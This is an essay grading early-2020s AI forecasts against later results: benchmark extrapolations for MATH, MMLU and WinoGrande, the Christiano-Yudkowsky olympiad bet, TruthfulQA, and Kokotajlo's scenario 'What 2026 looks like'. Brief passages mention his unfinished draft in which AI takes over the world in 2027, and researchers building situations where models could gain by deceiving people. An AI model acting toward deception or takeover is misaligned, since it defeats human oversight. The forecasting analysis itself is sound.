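Branwen guessed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that WinoGrande would "fall" by ten trillion parameters. This guess can be checked against two thresholds. The lower one is the 2020 record of 84.6%, held by a fine-tuned model. PaLM, with about a twentieth of that many parameters, narrowly passed it by scoring 85.1% when given a few examples. The higher threshold is human performance, about 94%. GPT-4's 87.5% and Claude 3 Opus's 88.5% are below it, though they are among the best few-shot results that developers have published. By 2025, most developers had stopped reporting the test.

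Branwen's guess has partly come true. A fine-tuned Google model called ST-MoE-32B reached 96.1% in 2022 with 269 billion parameters, but Branwen was looking at graphs of few-shot scores, and fine-tuning on thousands of WinoGrande questions makes a high score much easier to reach. Nobody had trained a dense model with ten trillion parameters by the end of 2025, so a larger model could still prove Branwen right about the higher threshold.

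### How far compute predicts scores

Four tests are too few to show whether this kind of extrapolation works in general. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI tested it on 36 models from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers hid the scores of the larger models and fitted an S-curve to the rest to predict them. For average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for predictions further ahead.

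Single tasks were harder to predict. The curve came within 10% for more than half of them, but it missed some by a lot, especially multiple-choice tasks. If every model in the sample still scores no better than chance, the curve also can't predict when a steep rise will begin.

Branwen had made a similar complaint in November 2021, in an online argument about whether AI progress is smooth. Branwen said that people who extended loss curves could not predict when models would solve well-known tests, or at what size they would become able to learn a task from examples. Epoch AI's results partly answer this, because they show that broad averages are predictable over one order of magnitude. But GPT-3 to Grok 4 spanned more than three, and the abilities Branwen cared about often appeared suddenly.

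### The MATH dataset

MATH is a set of high-school competition problems that require written answers and are not multiple choice. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released it in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. Their paper, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size.

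The estimate follows from their results for four fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points per order of magnitude in parameters. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more orders of magnitude. Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect anyone to build such a model. They concluded, as quoted by the blog Planned Obsolescence, that "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale" to make much progress.

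On June 30, 2022, Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%. Minerva was PaLM trained further on 26 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. It worked through each problem step by step many times and gave its most common answer. A smaller version with 62 billion parameters reached 43.4% using the same method. The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters was 24 orders of magnitude too high, so it counts as a miss.

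Yet the line was not far off. It gives about 10% at 540 billion parameters, and PaLM without the mathematical training scored 8.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would bring little at that scale and that better methods were needed, but they didn't foresee how soon those methods would come or how simple they would be.

### Paid forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH and MMLU, wanted better forecasts than researchers' informal guesses and in August 2021 commissioned some from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. Sixty to seventy people predicted the best score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

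| June 30 | MATH forecast, made in 2021 | Best MATH score | Best MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | about 90% |
| 2025 | 52% | over 97% | over 92% |

The 2024 MATH score comes from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized for mathematics. It made 256 attempts at each problem, and a second model picked the best one. The 2025 score is for a sample of 500 problems.

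The best model passed the 52% forecast for June 2025 on MATH early, by the second yearly check. The forecast was much too low as an estimate of the score, though it had surprised Steinhardt in 2021 by being so high, because most people would solve fewer than half of the problems. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% in 2022, and the result was about ten points higher. The 2022 results on both benchmarks fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges.

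The forecasters were closer on the two vision tests in the same contest. In 2022, models scored 75.3% at recognizing actions in short videos, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%. On a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture, they scored 66.6%, slightly below the forecast of 70.4%, so the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every test.

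Bad luck and weak incentives explain some of the error. Minerva appeared on the day the first forecasts closed, and if it had appeared a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better. The average prize per test was only about $80, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. That forecast had none of these problems, yet it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50% by 2026.

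Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH and MMLU results both fell well within his predicted ranges, MATH slightly below the middle and MMLU above it. The Hypermind forecasters predicted MATH scores well that year but again underestimated MMLU. The MATH question excluded calculators and other tools, which can raise scores considerably. In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code, when the best score without tools was about 70%.

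### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, made a public bet about AI performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each. Christiano expected AI to improve along visible trends, while Yudkowsky thought that trends often break and that the important changes come as surprises.

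Christiano first put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then looked through the olympiads from 2011 to 2020, decided an impressive machine might manage two of them and had some chance at four more, and raised the figure to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was then about 8%, with a median date of 2039.

The exact terms matter because the two had used different deadlines. Yudkowsky had talked about an AI having the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano's 2022 summary, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16% that an AI built before one of the olympiads could win gold under its time limits. Christiano repeated this version in a comment on the prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* because it was more precise. The bet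 follows the rules of an existing challenge, but neither of them insisted on its requirement that the developer release the model publicly beforehand.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results within days of the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Two days later, Google DeepMind announced an officially graded result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 of 42 points, exactly the score needed for gold (Willison, 2025). Both companies used models they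 had already trained, so the results satisfy the narrower terms as well as the looser ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky won the bet when it happened. The result favors his forecast by a factor of two, or one bit of evidence, which is what Christiano had agreed to concede.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and none did. The hardest problem usually meant the sixth, but it meant the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 the sixth counted, and both models failed it.

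The gold medal is not evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis either. Yudkowsky gave higher odds because he suspected that theorem proving needed a new method, as computer Go had, and not just more money. Google's 2024 system scored 28 points, a silver medal, after people translated the problems into a formal language. The 2025 version read and wrote ordinary text and explored several solutions in parallel, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. Models that reason at length before answering also changed the wider trend in a way nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that, on three of the four measures it examines, they brought a one-time jump in performance followed by progress two to three times as fast.

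### Later forecasters

Forecasters who had seen more evidence still guessed low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that later came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
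|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score reached in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached in 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |

These forecasts are too late to count toward the 2020 and 2021 record, but they show that the Hypermind result was not due to chance. General forecasting skill didn't help much here. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had been settled, on subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen prices. Both expected too much progress on green technology.

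Forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test by seven points and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20. Their task was easier than the 2021 forecasters' because they were predicting only one year ahead and many already expected rapid progress.

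### TruthfulQA, where larger models did worse

In all the cases so far, larger models did better, and the dispute was over how fast scores rose with size. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans found a case where larger models usually did worse. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. Within most families of models, the largest were the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, did 17% worse than a related model with 125 million.

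Lin and colleagues' explanation was that a language model learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes, and a better imitator repeats those mistakes more faithfully. They also selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which lowered GPT-3's score in particular, but that selection doesn't explain why other families of models showed the same pattern. They concluded that training models to do something other than imitate text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them larger.

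The downward trend in truthfulness did not hold as a forecast about better language models. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Gopher chose the truthful answer 29.5% of the time without examples, while the smaller Chinchilla did so 43.6% of the time. Chinchilla had the lower loss, meaning it predicted text better, so the imitation argument implied that it would be less truthful. However, its advantage came from more training data rather than more parameters.

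The advice about training has held up better, although it can't be scored because it gave no threshold. OpenAI reported in 2023 that after pretraining, GPT-4 was only slightly better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Post-training with human feedback then raised GPT-4's score to around 60%.

### Full marks and leaked questions

When models score near the top of a test, their scores can no longer show which forecast was right. Finnveden's straight lines and S-curves diverge above the halfway point, where the S-curves bend, but with enough compute both predict nearly full marks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates from a sample that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score of 93% may already be as high as the test can meaningfully measure. MMLU scores rose by 19 points in the year to June 2023 and by only a few in the next two years, but because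 there is little room for gains near the top, this slowdown doesn't show that models stopped improving.

Leaked test questions are a greater threat to the verdicts, because developers train on text from the web, which contains the tests. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, though in most cases removing them barely changed the scores. The 500-problem sample of MATH comes from a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI moved the other 4,500 test problems into its training data. Steinhardt had to exclude that experiment's best result, which was around ten points above the one that counted.

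Leaked test questions can only raise scores. They could make a "met" verdict too generous, but they would vindicate the predictions of leveling off only if they accounted for all of the gains. HellaSwag, AI2 ARC and MATH had all been public for years when the later models were trained. To measure the effect of leaks on a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions of the same kind in 2024. Several models scored a number of points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, but the leading models' scores fell very little.

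The olympiad result has the best protection. The organizers keep the problems secret until the contest, and both companies had their answers within days.

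## Year-by-year scenarios and dates for general intelligence

In 2021, people wanted to know much that test scores don't measure, such as whether anyone would pay for these models and how they would affect politics. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to answer such questions in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). The story, published on August 6, described one possible course of events for each year from 2022 to 2026. Other people made shorter dated forecasts, at least one of which gave a date for general intelligence.

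### The story

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued in the same way.

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind have models of about the same size that also learn from images. They fine-tune them as chatbots. Intellectuals find the chatbots shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers begin to link many calls to a model into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". A small bureaucracy might do online shopping. Asked for a USB stick, it searches the web, compares prices and places the order. A larger one passes the user's request to the shopping bureaucracy, or to another that builds websites. None of this is very useful yet.

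In the scenario for 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters. They take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but their revenue covers that cost within about another year. Venture capitalists invest heavily in apps, most of which don't work. Self-driving cars and delivery drones still seem far off.

In the scenario for 2024, models stop growing. Developers refine the models they have, and the largest training run stays at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Excitement fades because most people who want a chatbot already use one. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Russia and American political campaigns use language models to write and test persuasive content, and online platforms train their recommendation systems to nudge users' opinions.

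In the scenario for 2025, AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts do. Developers achieve this by building a "bureaucracy", a system of many neural networks, and training all of it with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. They now compete over how long their models work before answering. Safety researchers set traps in which a model could profit from treachery, but the results could support almost any conclusion.

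The methods developed for Diplomacy produce useful assistants in 2026. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly and investors are wildly excited about AI, but world economic growth has not sped up. Propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Chatbots talk about their own feelings and desires because users reward them for it.

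### What a story can be scored on

Kokotajlo offered this scenario as the most plausible detailed story he could write, and he expected reality to depart from it quickly. He kept several parts that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. He asked anyone who later criticized him for its errors to show a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

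If a story contains 35 independent claims and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 1 in 2,500, so a few wrong details do not discredit it. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the claims in his story, so nobody can check whether he was overconfident. His claims also depend on each other. For example, new chip factories catch up with demand in the same year that chatbots run short of new users, so one mistake about demand could make both claims wrong.

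The published version of *What 2026 looks like* also leaves out the boldest part of the story. In a comment added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo explained that his median date for general intelligence had been around 2029, and that in his unfinished draft AI takes over the world in 2027. He thought many readers who expected general intelligence to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing that it was leading to an AI takeover. The comment came too late to count toward the 2021 record, and its dates fall after the scoring date.

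### The 2025 grading

The fullest grading of Kokotajlo's story is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a February 2025 post on LessWrong, the forum where he had published it. The evaluator scored 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 for correctness and difficulty. Correctness runs from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty runs from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend supporting it).

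| Grade | Claims for 2022 | Claims for 2023 | Claims for 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column here adds up the yearly figures. The post's own totals, 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, omit two claims. The published average for correctness is 1.43, but the yearly counts give 1.34.

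These small errors are consistent with how informal the grading was. One person did it in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had not reviewed the whole list. For the claim about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the evaluator first cited a model that used less than a tenth of that, and replaced it when a reader objected. The evaluator also had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims about 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale of only two points, though it had no web access and its knowledge ended in October 2023. Some of the 35 claims could not get a verdict under the rules used here. For instance, "The hype is building" has no threshold to test it against.

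The difficulty scores are more informative than the count of correct claims. The evaluator multiplied each claim's correctness score by its difficulty score, and the products averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. Dividing this by the average correctness score gives an average difficulty of about 2.4, weighted by correctness. On the evaluator's scale, 2 means expert consensus and 3 means speculative but on trend. Every claim the evaluator graded as clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo therefore got much of his credit from fairly safe claims and did worse on bolder ones, with a few striking exceptions.

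Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter who found the story "surprisingly prescient", asked Kokotajlo how wild it had seemed when he wrote it. Kokotajlo answered that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. If so, the story reflects what a small group of insiders already believed in 2021 as much as Kokotajlo's own foresight. Most other people did not believe it, including the paid forecasters who greatly underestimated progress in mathematics that same month.

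### Claims about models

In early 2026, Collier reviewed the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and covered the two years that the LessWrong grading had left out. The verdicts below draw on both reviews and on Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Claim, with its year in the story | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023; training runs cost upward of $100 million | Met |
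| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (2024) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Met |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Met, early |
| The chip shortage eases (2024) | It got worse | Missed |
| Growth in chatbot use slows (2024) | It continued | Missed |
| AI matches human experts at Diplomacy (2025) | Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI | Partly met, early |
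| Developers make models run longer, not larger (2025) | They did both | Partly met |
| AI writes most of a LessWrong post that scores over 100 points (2025) | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier knew of one | Missed |

The evaluator was most impressed by the first two claims in the table and by a third, that nothing substantially larger than the 2023 models would appear in 2024. The compute figure is very close to that of a real model. Combined with half a trillion parameters, it implies about 17 trillion training tokens, which is nearly a description of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Kokotajlo may not have worked out the token count, since the scaling laws of 2021 recommended far less text for a model of that size. The pause in growth was short. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which had used about nine times as much compute. The story is inconsistent about parameters, because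 the half-trillion models of 2023 have no substantially larger successors in 2024, yet models are "trillions of parameters big already" in 2025.

Kokotajlo based his cost forecast on Cotra's, but he expected hardware and algorithms to improve about 50% faster and companies to spend a bit less. Both adjustments were in the right direction. But he expected a tenfold gain from hardware and another tenfold gain from better methods between 2020 and 2025. The actual gains were about sixteenfold in compute per dollar and, if the eight-month halving time held throughout, about 180-fold in algorithms. The combined saving would then be nearly 3,000-fold instead of 100-fold.

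Although Kokotajlo was a proponent of scaling, his best technical predictions were about what developers would do once they stopped enlarging their models. He told Collier that he had looked for the obvious next step each time and had been lucky with the exact years. He reasoned that a model that predicts text well could be retrained to write text well, which would give a chatbot. The chatbot could then learn to write notes to itself and search the web to improve its answers. After that, several copies could form "bureaucracies", calling on one another and checking each other's work. The notes correspond to what researchers now call chain of thought, and the bureaucracies to the frameworks that run AI agents. Since these predictions concern how models are trained and used, their accuracy doesn't favor the strong scaling hypothesis over the weak one.

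Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. In his story, language models become agents by playing games, first Diplomacy and then video games, but developers instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy well three years earlier than in the story, but Kokotajlo recalled that its developers had kept it anonymous because they thought people who knew it was an AI could trick it. When a reader asked whether GPT-3 was really obsolete yet, he conceded that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

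The AI companion predicted for 2026, which would chat with its user while they played a video game together, has not arrived on time either. Kokotajlo told Collier that a model must process an enormous number of image tokens to follow most video games, and that playing Minecraft with customers would not bring OpenAI much revenue. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side. Later results show that models were also slow to learn to play video games. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Claude model first finished Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s, in May 2026, and needed about 112,000 steps.

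### Chips, users and propaganda

The LessWrong evaluator had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones, and the worst misses support this. They include his predictions that interest would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would end. The evaluator found seven new chip factories that opened from 2022 to 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that many of the planned factories were late and that the shortage had become especially bad for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

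Collier suggested a general reason, that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world, but Kokotajlo rejected it. He had also written that self-driving cars were not coming soon, and he had never predicted robots everywhere. One error about factories is not enough to establish a pattern. If anything, he said, he had underestimated how far AI would spread. He had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 and said the number was already in the billions. His other example, the forecast that AI would not speed up economic growth in 2026, is less convincing because he cited no figures showing that AI had sped up growth.

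The story's largest error was predicting a surge of propaganda. In its version of 2026, Mormons have founded a "Christian Coalition" with its own email service, social network and payment system, all running on older models than the left's, and people who remember 2021 think of it as a golden age. Nothing close to this happened. The nearest events were Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social, neither of which depended on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the story, also lists this prediction among its errors. The story's passing reference to "Harris' election" in 2024 was also wrong, if it meant that she won.

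Kokotajlo explained to Collier that he had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies leaned left and moderated political speech heavily. He added AI to that trend and expected conservatives to leave for their own platforms. Instead, the companies moderated less, and some switched sides. The forecast therefore depended more on American politics than on language models, and political trends reverse more easily than scaling trends.

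He has not given up the claim entirely. He pointed out that the people who run bot networks do not publish their results, so the effect could be negligible or as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. That may be true, but the story describes an effect that people notice every day, with separate internets and Western governments in gridlock, and that prediction was wrong.

Kokotajlo's social predictions for 2025 and 2026 were more accurate when they concerned chatbots themselves. As he predicted, researchers spent much of 2025 building artificial situations in which a model could gain by deceiving people, and then argued about what the results meant. He also expected companies to train chatbots to deny having feelings at first, and customers to push them toward more interesting answers. He told Collier this was partly right. Chatbots initially gave flat denials, which did not last,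 but Collier thought Anthropic had changed its approach out of conviction rather than market pressure, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

### Shorter forecasts with deadlines

OpenAI's leaders published dated forecasts too. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote one for the education company DeepLearning.AI on December 30, 2020. He predicted that language models would start to become aware of the visual world in 2021, and that the next generation would create and edit images in response to text.

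Sutskever's forecast was met within days. On January 5, 2021, OpenAI announced DALL·E, a smaller relative of GPT-3 that draws pictures from written descriptions, and in December it published GLIDE, which can also edit them. Sutskever had helped build DALL·E, so his forecast was in effect advance notice of a product and is poor evidence of forecasting skill. He also predicted that the best models of 2021 would make those of 2020 look "dull and simple-minded", but he set no threshold for judging this. His idea that training on many images would help models understand text matters more for the scaling debate, but he called it an unproven aspiration, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

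In March 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), published *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay that proposes taxing companies and land to share the wealth he expected AI to create. He predicted that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. The deadline, March 2026, falls shortly after the scoring date, but chatbots were doing both by the end of 2025, so on a literal reading the forecast was met early.

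The *Sam Altman* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed AI predictions, grades his forecast as wrong. It objects that no system does this work reliably, at a professional standard and without human oversight, but Altman promised none of those things. It also counts against him that AI does not do assembly-line work, which he predicted within ten years and so is not due until 2031. The criticism is partly fair, because Altman set no standard of quality and GPT-3 could already produce a bad summary of a contract in 2020. A forecast this easy to satisfy earns little credit, and the phrase "programs that can think" adds nothing that an outsider could check.

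The reader who predicted a successor to GPT-3 within the year, in the comments on *Predictions for GPT-N*, made the opposite mistake by being specific about nearly everything. The reader predicted that the model would have trillions of parameters, come from a maker other than OpenAI, not be called GPT followed by a number, take in more text at once, and set records on many tasks. Another reader offered an even bet on whether OpenAI would build it, but the forecaster declined because they found betting money too stressful.

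The prediction did not come true. Google came closest with the trillion-parameter Switch Transformer, which it described in January 2021 but did not sell access to. The successor that mattered, GPT-4, came from OpenAI instead. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) dates its release to March 14, 2023, more than two years after the deadline.

### General intelligence in one to three years

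The boldest dated prediction from 2020 appeared in a Facebook post whose author expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, within one to three years. The author returned to it in a 2023 blog post, *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*. In the original post, the author argued, much like Branwen, that predicting the next token of any text includes predicting academic research and careful reasoning, so a model that does it better than people should be generally intelligent. GPT-3 seemed to the author close to human performance with language, so such a model might arrive soon.

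The last step was the weak one, because the blogger judged how close general intelligence was by how impressive GPT-3's output was. People could have seen this weakness at the time. Branwen's extrapolation of the loss curve from the same year, though uncertain, put human-level prediction no earlier than 2027.

No AGI existed by the end of 2023, so the claim was wrong. The blogger's 2023 post describes several obstacles. Language models invent facts, and experts can't correct them the way they would teach a person, so the models remain hard to rely on even in jobs where they could in theory do 80 to 90% of the work. In 2020 the blogger believed, based on a remark by Branwen, that a failed prompt never proves a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might bring it out. ChatGPT's success convinced the blogger that this matters less, because most people judge a model by how it responds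 to plain requests, and an ability that only a skilled prompter can find hardly counts.

The blogger also mentions that the date relied partly on expected major improvements in architecture. Image generators had improved in this way, but researchers had tried many replacements for the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and none had clearly beaten it at large sizes. The strong scaling hypothesis did not require a new architecture, so the missed date counts against the blogger's optimism more than against the hypothesis.

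The blogger concluded that next-word prediction was still enough and that "just the timing is wrong". The blogger based the new window, 2026 to 2038, on a joking rule that a software engineer's estimates should be multiplied by six. With this window, a missed date might not count against the theory until 18 years after the original post.

Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and a few others at Anthropic and OpenAI had also been too optimistic about reaching AGI by early 2026. He gave no dates or documents, so their predictions can't be scored. He considered them a small minority compared with the many people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years and now accept that it may arrive in the 2030s.

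Some events happened earlier than proponents predicted. Export controls came two years before Kokotajlo's date and competent Diplomacy play three years before, while the date for general intelligence failed outright. The early arrivals were single, well-defined events, whereas general intelligence requires many abilities at once and can't arrive until the slowest of them does. It is less clear how much accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead. The share of Kokotajlo's claims that the evaluator graded as fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, but the 2024 chapter also contains most of the claims about propaganda, a harder subject, which may explain part of the decline.

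His next scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable forecasts was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Informed people still disagree about what comes next. In November 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They were closer on whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, with Kokotajlo putting the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

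## Lists of tasks that larger models would fail

Kokotajlo and Altman described what AI would do, while other people collected tasks that it failed. A list of failures is easier to check than a scenario because anyone can type the same prompts into a newer model. But a list of GPT-3's failures is a forecast only if someone also predicts that larger models will fail the same tasks.

### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

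In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. After GPT-3 came out, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote new prompts for the larger model. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran the prompts.

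Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list all 157 runs from August 2020. The runs used about 80 prompts, and Summers-Stay tried nearly all of them both at a temperature of 0, where GPT-3 always produces the most probable continuation, and at his preferred settings, with a temperature of 0.7, where each word is chosen partly by chance. Most prompts were the beginning of a short everyday story, and continuing it sensibly required some grasp of physical objects, time, space, biology or people's motives.

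In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half and remove the top half. GPT-3 got another story right, in which a hotel keeper gives a traveler long directions to a bridge and warns that anyone who reaches the Masonic lodge in Gloucester has gone too far. When the traveler comes upon a building marked as a Masonic lodge, GPT-3 placed the traveler in Gloucester, past the bridge.

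Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well without recording how many. The 45% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-3 showed common sense.

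In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis print six of the failures and conclude that GPT-3 is "a fluent spouter of bullshit" that learns how words go together and nothing about the world. They knew that rewording a prompt could correct an answer. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when a longer prompt asked whether the juice mixture was dangerous or safe. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument about reliability but a weaker one about what the model had learned.

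Marcus and Davis wrote almost nothing about larger models. They argued that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit" since GPT-2, and that more data does not make for "trustworthy intelligence". These claims can't be scored because the article includes no test, date or model size. Marcus and Davis also didn't predict that the next model would fail these six prompts, although many people later treated each corrected answer as a refuted forecast.

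### The same prompts on later models

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran both sets of published failures on the latest version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022) he reports that it got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly they are graded, and 4.5 of the six from the Technology Review article. For the dining table prompt, its answer was now to remove the legs. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. GPT-3's answer still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but noted that this was not normal court attire.

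Within days, Davis and Marcus published *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), in which they re-ran nearly the whole set on the new version and found much less improvement.

| | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With samples this small, a gain of five points could easily be chance. Alexander found a larger gain because he tested only prompts that the old version had failed, so he could see improvements but not losses. GPT-3 got some questions wrong in 2022 that it had answered correctly in 2020. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it answered seven in 2020 and five in 2022. Since the answers are partly random, a model will also tend to do better on a second try at prompts it failed, even if it hasn't changed.

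The re-run also has weaknesses. Marcus and Davis had screened the prompts against a version of GPT-3, which should make any different model look slightly better. But their grading was severe. In one story, a diner has cold tomato soup and no spoon. One answer sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but they failed it because it added that a fork might work instead. They did find that the new version went off topic less often and made subtler errors.

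Neither exercise provides much evidence about the effect of model size. Alexander called the new version bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions.

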